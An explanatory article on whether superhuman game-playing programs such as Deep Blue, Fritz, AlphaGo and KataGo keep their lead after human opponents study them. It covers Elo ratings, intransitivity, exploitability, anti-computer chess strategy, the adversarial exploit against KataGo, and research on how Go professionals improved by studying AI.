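# Whether superhuman game-playing AI stays dominant after human opponents adapt

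## Dominance in games and how it is measured

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at a series of games that people once treated as tests of intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue won a chess match against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 at Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Over the next three years programs beat leading professionals at poker and at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Most of these matches were short, and the human players knew little about how their opponent played. Afterwards people had time to study the programs' games, run copies at home, look for weaknesses and play again. Winning the first match does not show whether a program kept its lead after that. This question also bears on a wider dispute over whether superior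 intelligence gives a decisive or only a limited advantage in open-ended conflict.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against the program KataGo with a two-stone head start. In an interview with the newspaper Busan Ilbo the next day, he said that games without a head start were still too hard, and that humans could barely hold out at that level even at their best (Kim, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*). Yet Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had already used a trick to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games without computer help, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023).

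Dominance means winning nearly all games against the best humans on equal terms, and KataGo is dominant by that standard. Shin was describing its overall strength at Go, which is consistent with Pelrine's finding that it plays badly against one particular plan. Pelrine's plan was a counter-strategy, a way of playing chosen because it works against one particular opponent.

### How the programs choose their moves

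A chess or Go program chooses its moves by evaluating positions and searching ahead. Evaluation gives a position a number for how likely each side is to win. Search looks through possible moves and replies, evaluates the positions they lead to, and picks the move with the best result. For decades, chess programmers wrote the evaluation by hand, assigning values to features such as a bishop or a safe king. KataGo gets its evaluation from a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training. The network's two main outputs are the policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

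KataGo's search builds a tree of continuations one position at a time. At each step, the program starts from the position on the board and follows moves that the policy rates highly or that have turned out well so far, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the estimate to update its assessment of every move along the path. Go programmers measure the amount of search in visits per move, roughly the number of times the program repeats this process. Wang and colleagues estimated that one KataGo network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and well above the best humans alive with 4,096 visits per move.

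The weights come from self-play, training in which a program improves by playing copies of itself. Training pushes the policy toward the moves that the search preferred and the value toward the actual result of the game. Because the network plus search picks better moves than the network alone, a network that learns to imitate the search gets stronger, and the next round of search starts from a better network. (The StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs also trained against versions of themselves, but in a match they act straight from the network, without this kind of search.)

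Self-play can leave weaknesses in a program, even though each copy is rewarded for exploiting the other's mistakes. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on play that no opponent can beat, but real training runs stop well short of that. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and a program gets practice only in the kinds of position that its copies reach. Training tends to remove the weaknesses that come up in these games, but a weakness can survive any number of games if none of them exposes it.

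A program's weights usually stay fixed after training, so anything a human learns about it in one game still applies in the next. Developers can also update a program between games. KataGo's developers began adding positions from an attack to its training in December 2022, and after that, anyone with an old trick had to check whether it still worked. The old networks can still be downloaded, so a claim that somebody "beat KataGo" means little without the version and the number of search visits.

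### What a rating measures

The usual yardstick for strength in chess and Go is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400))

Here D is the first player's rating lead and E is that player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. A 400-point lead gives E = 1/(1 + 10^(-1)), or about 91%, and an 800-point lead gives E = 1/(1 + 10^(-2)), or about 99%. After each game the loser passes points to the winner, and more if the result was a surprise. In a common version, a player's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is the actual score. A favourite with a 400-point lead gains about 3 points for a win and drops about 29 for a loss.

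*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) explains that ratings are relative, so adding the same constant to everyone's rating doesn't change the predicted results. That study used the board game Hex and could set perfect play at zero because a program called MoHex plays small Hex boards perfectly. Nobody has a perfect player for chess or full-size Go, so a rating 800 points above the human champion's shows how far a program is ahead of the champion, but not how far it is from perfect play.

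The bigger limitation is that Elo reduces a player to a single number. The formula assumes skill is transitive, so if A is favoured against B and B against C, then A must be favoured against C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives rock-paper-scissors as a counterexample. All three moves end up with the same rating, so the formula predicts an even contest between paper and rock, which paper wins every time. The paper also reports a milder cycle among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo built on its value network beat a version built on its policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat an older program, Zen, in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings picked the wrong favourite in two of those three pairings.

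If cycles exist, a player's rating depends on which opponents it faces. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that whenever skill is not fully transitive in the way Elo requires, at least two ways of pairing up the same players lead to different final ratings. These differences can be small even when a player has a serious weakness. Suppose a hypothetical program scores 99% against a pool of equally rated opponents, which puts it 798 points above them. If one game in every thousand is instead against someone who knows a trick that beats it 90% of the time, its overall score falls to 98.9% and its lead to about 783 points, a drop nobody would notice. If no one in the pool knows the trick, the rating does not change at all. This is roughly what happened with KataGo, which came out in 2019. Many professionals and enthusiasts used it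 for sparring and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues could tell, nobody had exploited its weakness before they did.

Elo ratings are still useful. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes that cycles occur in StarCraft II and Dota 2, but also that transitivity seems to hold for many players, which is why so many sports use Elo. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports violations of transitivity even in human chess, the game Elo designed the system for. Wang and colleagues found a cycle in Go that includes KataGo: KataGo beats human professionals, the program they trained to attack it beats KataGo, and most amateurs beat the attacking program. Before that attack, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, which suggested that cycles should matter little among the strongest players.

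### Best responses and exploitability

A rating summarizes results against the opponents a player has faced. Game theorists use a different measure for how badly a player could do against the worst possible opponent, which a very simple program can illustrate.

Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors, choosing rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Against an opponent who picks uniformly at random, the program breaks even on average. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it loses when it plays rock (40%) and wins when it plays scissors (30%), so it loses an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a game. An opponent who always played rock would break even on average, and one who always played scissors would lose 0.1 points a game. Any mixture of the three moves earns a weighted average of these three results, so no strategy earns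 more against this program than always playing paper.

Always playing paper is the best response to this program, meaning the strategy that scores highest against it. A strategy's exploitability is how much a best response would win against it beyond the value of the game, which is what a player gets when both sides play perfectly. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of zero, so the program's exploitability is 0.1 points a game. In a two-player zero-sum game, where each side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is one that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, this means playing each option a third of the time, which has an exploitability of zero.

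The equilibrium strategy is safe, but it does not take advantage of weak opponents. It averages exactly zero against someone who always plays paper, while scissors would win a point in every game. The paper player does well against the flawed program but is about as exploitable as a player can be. The same is true of an adversary, a program trained only to beat one other program. The adversaries that Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs.

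The best response in rock-paper-scissors takes a minute to work out, but nobody can compute it for Go because the game is far too large. Researchers instead train an adversary to beat the program and measure how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on how exploitable the program is. If the attack fails, the program may still have a weakness that nobody has found.

### Three ways to beat a dominant program

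Press coverage tends to conflate different achievements. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, from September 2026, begins by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. But Shin had a two-stone head start, and Pelrine had beaten KataGo years earlier without one.

Humans might close the general skill gap. They would then score better on equal terms against all strong programs, including ones they had never studied, and their ratings would rise. Of the three outcomes, only this one would end a machine's dominance in the ordinary sense.

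Humans may also start winning because they have found a flaw in one program. Their results against that program then improve drastically even though they have not become better players, and an update may end the wins. Wang and colleagues distinguish such a flaw from superior play by looking for a cycle in which the attacker beats the program, the program beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the attacker. They also track how much computing the attack needs, because anyone could beat KataGo by training a similar program for longer, without exposing any particular flaw.

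The last possibility is that humans win with a handicap, an agreed head start such as extra stones in Go or a missing piece for the stronger side in chess. A handicap measures the gap between the players, so winning with a smaller one than before is real progress, but the gap remains. Shin chose the two-stone handicap because he expected that he could not win an even game, and he told Kim that he did not consider the result a victory over the AI. He did gain confidence that humans could narrow the gap.

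### The conditions of a match

How strongly a result supports a claim of dominance depends on the terms of play, five of which matter in nearly every contest between humans and machines.

Access to a copy of the program probably helps human opponents most. Someone who can run it at home can test ideas against it thousands of times, or have a computer do the testing. Wang and colleagues let their adversary query KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights, which is about what anyone with a copy of the software can do. A professional who first plays an unreleased program on match day can't prepare this way.

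The number of games played limits what can be concluded from the results. A player rated 200 points below an opponent scores about 24% per game and, leaving draws aside, wins a best-of-three match about one time in seven. ELF OpenGo, another Go program, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. If those games are treated as independent trials, the results rule out, at 95% confidence, only a loss rate above roughly 14%, so the program's rating lead could have been as small as a little over 300 points. The games also didn't reveal the weakness that humans later used to beat ELF OpenGo. Small edges take even more games to detect. The paper player in the example above would need around 280 games before an average gain of 0.1 was two standard errors above zero.

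Time limits affect both sides. A program with less time searches less, so the same program is in effect a different opponent under different limits. In Shin's match, according to the Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. Shin had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move.

Whether a human's discoveries about a program stay useful depends on whether the developer updates it between games. An overnight fix can make a week of study useless, but if the program stays unchanged, its human opponents can study it for as long as they like.

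Restrictions on the game can favour either side. Organisers may allow only some of the characters in a video game, or only the two-player form of poker, because the program can handle nothing else. They may also slow the program's actions to roughly human speed, so that the result depends more on decisions and less on reflexes.

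## Chess: positions that engines misjudged

Grandmasters kept playing even matches against chess programs, known as engines, for about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. For part of that time, they had success with anti-computer play, which meant passing over the objectively best moves in favour of moves that led to positions the engine evaluated inaccurately. The method worked against engines in general because the engines of the time all chose their moves in much the same way.

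### How anti-computer play worked

An engine of that period searched to a certain depth, assuming best play by both sides, and applied its handwritten evaluation only to the positions at the end. Programmers count depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 35. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique that skips lines that cannot change the final choice, reduces that factor to about √35, or 6, at best. Even then, searching five plies deeper takes about 7,000 times as much computing.

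Engines searched only a limited number of moves ahead, and a threat beyond that limit affected an engine's choice only if the evaluation happened to detect it. The chess programmer Hans Berliner named this problem the horizon effect in 1973. If an engine searches 14 plies ahead and its opponent starts an attack that breaks through after 24, every line the engine examines during the first ten plies ends before the breakthrough. By the time the search reaches it, there may be no defence left.

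Slow attacks work best when nothing else is happening, so human players tried to block the pawns. Pawns never move backwards, and two opposing pawns that meet head-on stop each other. Once they lock across the middle of the board, the other pieces have few open lines and little to capture. Most of the move sequences an engine can examine then end in nearly the same evaluation, and trivial differences decide its move. A human can work out where a knight should stand in 15 moves' time and plan backwards from there. Short traps were useless against an engine because search is good at spotting them.

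A losing player could aim for a fortress, a position that the stronger side cannot break into despite having more material. The defender can then draw under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Engines with handwritten evaluations mostly counted material, so they scored many fortresses as wins. The chess blogger Mackenzie describes a 2004 game against a weakened version of the engine Fritz that ended in a draw on move 192, although Fritz had rooks against lesser pieces. A later version, Fritz 9, still put the stronger side 2.6 pawns ahead after 15 minutes of analysis. Mackenzie found one plan for breaking in but thought the defender could probably stop it.

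Some players also made unusual opening moves to take the engine out of its opening book, a stored library of prepared moves, so that it had to start calculating for itself early. This tactic had a poor record. Kasparov played odd openings against Deep Blue in 1997 and got worse positions than usual. He wrote afterwards that playing anti-computer chess had also meant playing "anti-Kasparov chess".

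### Kasparov's closed game against X3D Fritz

The clearest example of the method is the third game of Kasparov's match against X3D Fritz in New York in November 2003. Kasparov played White and was one game behind. By his twelfth move, four pairs of pawns blocked each other head to head. His pawns pointed towards the queenside (the left half from White's point of view), where Black had a weak pawn on the edge. Black's only active plan was to advance its kingside pawns and attack there.

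Kasparov took the weak pawn on move 16, spent the next few moves guarding against tactics, and then walked his king to the queenside, behind his own pawns. Meanwhile Fritz, playing Black, moved its queen from d7 to e6, h6 and g6, then back to e6 and d7. It never moved its f-pawn. The grandmaster Karsten Mueller (2003), in *(1) Kasparov,G (2830)*, recommended advancing that pawn at several points and wondered whether the programmers had stopped the engine from weakening its king's cover. Kasparov pushed a pawn down the edge of the board, broke up Black's queenside and prepared to bring his rooks in.

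Fritz's operators resigned on move 45. The engine still evaluated White as only about a pawn and a half ahead, according to ChessBase, which makes Fritz and runs a chess news site.

The Washington Times (2003) compared the game with one from the 1948 world championship, in which Samuel Reshevsky and Paul Keres reached the same position after eleven moves. Keres, playing Black, started pushing his kingside pawns on the next move and won. The opening was therefore not lost for Black. Fritz lost because it did not find the plan that Keres had found at once.

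A closed position did not guarantee a good result, though. ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout* reports that Kasparov also got the kind of position he wanted in game two, but lost after a blunder. Earlier that year, he had also closed the position in the fourth game of his match with Deep Junior, and according to FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* he struggled to draw.

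The statistician Jeff Sonas examined five years of human-computer games in *How (not) to play chess against computers* (2003). Computers did badly in the Sicilian and the King's Indian, which have a reputation for sharp tactics, and unusually well in the quieter French and Ruy Lopez, the opposite of what players expected. Sonas warned that there might be too few games to trust this pattern, but he was more confident about playing style. Grandmasters who often won by sacrificing material did worse against computers than their ratings predicted, and three of the boldest, including Kasparov, played at least 200 points below expectation. Avoiding gambles that an engine could refute may explain some of the benefit of anti-computer play.

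### Results on equal terms

The table lists the main even matches from 1997 on at slow, tournament-style time limits. Wins, draws and losses are from the human side.

| Year | Match | Wins | Draws | Losses | Access to the program beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Kasparov v. Deep Blue | 1 | 3 | 2 | None |
| 2002 | Kramnik v. Deep Fritz | 2 | 4 | 2 | Copy for several months |
| 2003 | Kasparov v. Deep Junior | 1 | 4 | 1 | Copy of an earlier version |
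| 2003 | Kasparov v. X3D Fritz | 1 | 2 | 1 | Ordinary Fritz on public sale |
| 2004 | Three grandmasters v. three engines, Bilbao | 1 | 5 | 6 | Fritz and Junior on sale, Hydra not |
| 2005 | Adams v. Hydra | 0 | 1 | 5 | None |
| 2005 | Three former champions v. three engines, Bilbao | 1 | 6 | 5 | Fritz and Junior on sale, Hydra not |
| 2006 | Kramnik v. Deep Fritz | 0 | 4 | 2 | Copy for about six weeks |
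| 2008 | Milov v. Rybka (two even games) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rybka on public sale |

The humans won 5 of 24 games and scored 48% of the points up to 2003, but from 2004 they won 2 of 38 and scored 28%. The share of draws fell less, from 54% to 45%.

Kasparov had beaten an earlier Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* describes how the IBM team then prepared in secret for the rematch, while only a smaller version of the machine toured the country. IBM did not give Kasparov the new machine's recent games, and its engineers could modify the program between games. He lost the rematch 3½–2½, and IBM dismantled the machine without granting him another match. Six games, the last decided by an early blunder, are weak evidence of which side was stronger. In a 1998 match under mixed time limits, Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 5–3 overall to the engine Rebel but won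 the two-game section at normal tournament speed.

Kramnik got better terms in 2002. He had months to practise against a copy of Deep Fritz, whose developers had frozen the code before the match. He won two of the first four games after simplifying the position. Trading queens lets an engine search deeper because there are fewer moves to consider, but it also removes most of the sudden tactics that punish a human's mistakes. The developers studied those games during two rest days and, according to ChessBase, chose openings that kept the queens on. Fritz won games five and six, although Kramnik resigned the sixth in a position he could have defended. The match ended 4–4.

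Kasparov's contract for the Deep Junior match addressed both issues. The rules in ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003) entitled him to a working copy of the program from its latest official competition, or from six months before the match if that was more recent. They also let Junior's team change anything between games. Kasparov could therefore study the engine in advance, but the version he faced in New York might differ. The match ended 3–3, and his match against X3D Fritz ended 2–2, as ChessBase's *Kasparov vs X3D Fritz match finishes 2-2 after game four draw* (2003) reports.

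In June 2005 the British grandmaster Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, lost 5½–½ to Hydra, a purpose-built machine with 32 processors. In ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), the grandmaster John Nunn pointed out that Adams could not have had a copy to prepare with, since Hydra was a machine rather than a program. The chess writer Mig Greengard also blamed the preparation, saying that Adams had played "normal" chess with no visible plan for facing a computer. But Nunn also saw something new in how well Hydra played quiet, semi-closed positions, and Greengard wrote that strong humans could now lose consistently without blundering.

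Five months later, Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in Bilbao. This is the last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions, and it owed little to anti-computer strategy. David Levy, the match arbiter, writes in *Bilbao* (2005) that Ponomariov was winning until he forgot about en passant, the rule that lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just moved two squares past it. His position fell apart, but Fritz then played a bishop move that looked winning and actually lost. Fritz's operator resigned 17 plies (half-moves) later, and even then the engine had not yet lost the decisive material. The position was open and tactical, but the refutation lay further ahead than Fritz could search.

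Kramnik's second match, in Bonn in 2006, was a fairer test of the method. He had a copy of Deep Fritz from mid-October, although the final version had an updated opening book. During games he could see the book moves on Fritz's screen, and the operators turned the monitor away once the engine left its book (ChessBase, 2006). He steered the first five games into slow manoeuvring, but Deep Fritz was very good at those positions by then, and even near-perfect play got him only draws, according to The Washington Times (2006). In game two he overlooked a checkmate on the next move. *How could Kramnik overlook the mate?* (ChessBase, 2006) shows that he could have forced a draw instead. He needed a win in game six, so he chose a sharp opening, but he lost the game and with it the match, 4–2.

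Fast online games kept the old weaknesses visible a little longer. In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in a game with three minutes per side. According to Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura let the engine advance its pawns until the board was blocked, then gave up two rooks for lesser pieces. Rybka evaluated the position as well in its favor but had no way to break through. To avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule, it opened the position with a pawn move, which was a mistake, and Nakamura won in 271 moves.

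Deep Junior had nearly lost to Ponomariov in the same way in 2005. *8:4 final score for the machines* (Levy, 2005) reports that Junior scored the position slightly in its own favour, pushed a pawn after almost 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and soon had to defend. An engine that misjudges a fortress loses only half a point by that error alone, but Rybka lost the whole point because it also avoided the draw.

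### Why the method stopped working

Better software probably helped the engines more than faster computers did. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, an engine running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It performed at a higher level than Deep Blue had while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Part of the difference came from selective search. Newer engines cut off unpromising moves early and use the time saved to search the others more deeply, so the attack that takes 24 plies to break through is more likely to fall within range.

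The evaluation also improved. Stockfish, a free engine that leads most computer rating lists, began evaluating positions with a neural network in 2020. The training examples include evaluations from deep searches, so the network can learn that a certain pawn structure tends to lead to trouble, even if it starts 30 moves later. A search of the same depth then finds plans it would have missed before.

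Developers also fixed faults after opponents exposed them. Sonas suggested in 2003 that programmers could lower the evaluation of positions with all 16 pawns still on the board, so that the engine would open lines early. Stockfish shrinks its evaluation towards zero as moves pass without a capture or pawn move, so shuffling pieces in front of a fortress scores lower than making progress. The developer of the shogi program AWAKE, by contrast, had to leave a known fault in place, and a professional used it to win in 2015.

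Engines still misjudge some positions in 2025 and 2026, but mostly artificial ones. The best-known example is a puzzle that the Penrose Institute, founded by the physicist Roger Penrose, published in 2017. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against a king and four pawns. The queen and rooks are trapped behind Black's own pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White draws by keeping the king on light squares. A beginner can follow this argument, but an engine that counts material gives Black a huge advantage. In a real game, a player starts with only one dark-squared bishop, so Black would have to promote two pawns to bishops to reach this position.

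Fortresses occur in real games, usually in endgames with few pieces left. To reach one against a modern engine, a player has to survive the opening and middlegame without losing too much to hold it. The best evidence that anyone could produce blocked positions on purpose comes from Nakamura's fast games, which are almost two decades old.

### The rating gap and the draw

Computer rating lists put Stockfish at around 3,600 or a little higher. Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human for many years, has recently been rated about 2,840. Taken at face value, the gap of nearly 800 points gives Stockfish an expected score of about 99% against him.

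The engines' rating lead over humans is much less certain than it looks. Engines earn their ratings against other engines, and humans against other humans. Because ratings are relative, the two lists can be compared only through games between engines and humans, and there have been almost none on equal terms since 2008. Humans scored 28% in the matches from 2004 on, which corresponds to an engine lead of about 170 points. Any larger estimate relies on newer engines beating older ones, and an improvement measured that way may not carry over in full to games against people.

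Draws make the gap harder still to pin down. If a human never wins but draws a fraction q of the games, the human's score is q/2, and the engine's rating lead works out as

D = 400 × log₁₀((1 − q/2)/(q/2))

If an engine draws half its games against a human and wins the rest, its rating lead is about 190 points. If it draws a tenth, the lead is about 510, and at 800 points the human draws only about one game in 50. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, and top engines draw so often from the normal starting position that engine tournaments use openings that favour one side to get decisive games. An engine therefore has a capped edge against an opponent good enough to hold the draw, meaning that its advantage stays limited however strong it is.

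It is unclear whether any human is good enough. Kramnik drew four of six games in 2006, and without his blunder in game two he might not have had to gamble in game six. Adams had drawn only one of six the year before, and four of Indonesia's best players managed 3 draws and no wins in 16 games against four engines, according to Weeks's *The Year 2005 in Review*. In 2008 the grandmaster Vadim Milov played Rybka and had White in both games that started with equal material. ChessBase's *the milov vs rybka handicap match* reports that he lost one and drew the other by reaching an endgame he could easily hold a pawn down, even though Rybka was set to avoid draws.

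All of these games predate neural-network evaluation, and most human-engine matches since then have given the human extra material. A top grandmaster playing only for a draw might draw more often than the one game in 50 predicted from ratings, since ratings come from games in which players usually also try to win. Nobody has played a long match on even terms that would settle this question.

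## Go professionals after AlphaGo: what study of the programs achieved

In Go, the even contest between the best humans and the best program lasted little more than a year, whereas chess grandmasters still won occasional even games for eight years after Deep Blue. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Around New Year 2017, an account named Master won all 60 of its fast games against leading professionals on Asian Go servers, and DeepMind then confirmed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

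Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but the game was less close than that suggests. AlphaGo chose its moves to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. If Master's 63 wins are treated as independent trials, they rule out a loss rate above about 5%, which implies a lead of at least 500 rating points. That estimate depends heavily on the 60 fast games, and short time limits probably favour a program.

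### Lee's move 78

Lee won only the fourth game, after he had already lost the match. Playing White, he took territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build a large, loose framework in the centre, which he then had to break into. Most commentators thought he was losing when he wedged a stone between two black ones in the middle of that framework.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing this move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search spent most of its effort on moves that its policy network rated as likely, so it had probably barely explored this one. But the search could still choose a move with a low estimate, as it did with AlphaGo's own most famous move, move 37 of the second game, which was also estimated at 1 in 10,000.

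The more serious error came after Lee had played. AlphaGo could now search for replies with his stone on the board, and it still chose a bad one. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes tweets in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that the program's value network put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the estimate did not drop sharply until move 87. For eight moves the evaluation was badly wrong, and the search did not follow the critical line far enough to correct it, much as chess engines used to miss attacks that lay beyond their search depth. AlphaGo then played a string of weak moves and resigned.

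Lee could not turn move 78 into a method, because it depended on the exact arrangement of stones around it and nobody could make AlphaGo reach that arrangement again. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said after the game that self-play leaves holes in the program's knowledge, and that it is hard to say when and where they will appear (reported by beSUCCESS). To find another hole, Lee would have needed a copy of the program and a lot of time, but he had no copy and the fifth game was two days later. He asked to switch to Black for that game because he thought a win with Black would be worth more. Hassabis (2016) acknowledged in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that AlphaGo made an early move that looked like a mistake, but the program won a close game after 280 moves.

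When Lee retired in 2019, he attributed his win to a bug and said that move 78 did not work against the correct reply. DeepMind had trained stronger versions after that win, and it retired AlphaGo after the Ke match without releasing it. By contrast, the people who found the trick that later beat KataGo could test it on a copy of the program as often as they liked.

### How professionals study with the programs

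After losing to AlphaGo, Ke said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). Free programs based on AlphaGo's ideas appeared from 2017 on, so professionals could at least start consulting programs stronger than themselves.

The most basic way to study with a program is to check a move. A player enters a position, and the program lists its top moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. KataGo also estimates the final score. In an August 2026 interview with the game designer Frank Lantz in *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse said he thinks this feature made KataGo much more useful for learning than earlier programs, because people judge a game by counting points. For example, Morse might guess that one way of playing a corner gains half a point over another,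 then check with KataGo. If KataGo estimates that it loses three points, he tries to work out why.

Players also check their finished games to count how often they chose the program's preferred move. Shin Jin-seo's accuracy has earned him the nickname "Shintelligence", according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo*, and the coach of the South Korean national team says Shin absorbs AI moves better than other professionals. Professionals as a whole now play more like the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes research that replayed 300 years of human games and found that agreement with an AlphaGo-style program rose steeply from 2017.

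In some openings a single wrong move does so much damage that players memorise the program's replies many moves ahead. The best-known example is the flying knife, a long fight that fills a corner of the board. Morse says that professionals still make mistakes in it after years of study, but Shin played it without a mistake in the second game of his two-stone match. Memorising helps less in most openings, because either player can leave a standard sequence halfway through to play somewhere more urgent. Morse thinks top players now memorise fewer exact sequences and try to learn the principles behind the program's openings.

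Lee has mixed feelings about learning Go from AI. Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports that he told Google Korea in 2024 it was like looking at the answer sheet. Yet in Google's *8 years later*, he wrote that students can learn far more from games played by AI. Shin told Busan Ilbo that players should try to understand AI, not imitate it. He seems to follow his own advice. Morse has heard him, in commentaries on his own games, say that a move KataGo recommends is one of the program's errors.

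### How much better professionals became

It is hard to tell from match results whether professionals improved, because they mostly play each other, and if they all improve by the same amount, their win rates stay the same. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) instead used KataGo to grade human moves.

The study covered the first 60 moves of professional games from 1950 to 2021, about 5.86 million moves. For each one, KataGo used 10,000 simulated continuations to pick its own move in the same position, then estimated the chance of winning after its move and after the human's. The human move's quality score is 100 minus the difference between those two chances in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the human's gives 49%, the human's move scores 97.

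To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. They subtracted the move's number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence comes at move 10 scores 50. This score tends to fall over the decades as players use up the possible sequences.

After controlling for differences between players, the researchers found that decision quality barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Novelty jumped at the same time. On average, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11. Novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than ordinary ones before AlphaGo, and the gap shrank to 0.09 points afterwards.

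Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move would add up to roughly 18 percentage points, by KataGo's estimate, against an opponent who had not improved. The real benefit between humans is probably smaller, because that estimate assumes very strong play for the rest of the game, and humans often lose a small lead later on.

Pure memorisation of the program's moves is unlikely to explain the players' improvement. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. Quality rose between moves 21 and 50, even though 99% of games have left every known sequence by move 21. It also rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. When Shin and colleagues added to the database 600,000 moves from games between programs, dated just before the change, the jump in novelty remained. These tests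 can't exclude looser imitation, in which a player picks a move because it resembles what KataGo would do.

Professionals train with KataGo, and the study also uses it to score their moves. Someone who trains with it will learn to play the moves it rates highly, including those it rates wrongly, and get a better score for them. If a professional finds a move that is better than KataGo's, the score may go down. KataGo is so much stronger than any human that its ratings are usually more accurate, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole rise in scores. It would still be useful to have professionals play the same unchanged program every few years to see whether they do better. The study also doesn't measure play after move 60, and the games in Lee's match lasted between 176 and 280 moves.

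In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived change in opening moves. This is compatible with professionals having improved, because Beheim looked at the first two moves of each game, and a professional can start in the same corners as before and still play the next 50 moves better.

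A natural experiment suggests that the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone does not prove. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Korean Army players without access to the programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of the first free neural-network engine in early 2017. The gain levelled off at two points in under two years, and younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Most of the benefit seems to have come quickly, which is a reason to doubt that further study of the programs would close the remaining gap.

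### The gap in even games

The programs improved as well. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, beat the Master version 89–11 within months of the Ke match, as Gobet and Sala note. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 360 points over a program that professionals had never beaten. Volunteers now donate computing power to train KataGo, and its developers welcome positions it gets wrong so they can train it on them.

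Beheim puts the highest human rating below 3,900 and AlphaGo Zero's at 5,185. A gap of nearly 1,300 points implies that the best human would win about one even game in 1,600, but the exact figure is unreliable because AlphaGo Zero's rating, like those of chess engines, comes almost entirely from games against other programs. The gap must still be large. Morse reports that the program FineArt wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals while giving them two stones, and it would presumably win more without the handicap.

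The programs may have little room left to improve. Morse believes that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, because the strongest programs beat each other by such small margins. If so, humans could catch up somewhat even while the programs keep training. But programs that learned in similar ways may share errors that would not show up in games between them. Morse's estimate also assumes a perfect player who does not know KataGo's particular weaknesses, and one who did could win by much more.

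Humans' biggest weakness is judging positions accurately. Morse thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in their 2026 match, in which KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. But Shin might see two lines of play that lead to completely different positions, one worth a point more than the other, and have no reliable way to tell which is better, whereas KataGo usually can. Humans therefore typically lose to programs through a long series of mistakes worth a fraction of a point each, without an obvious blunder.

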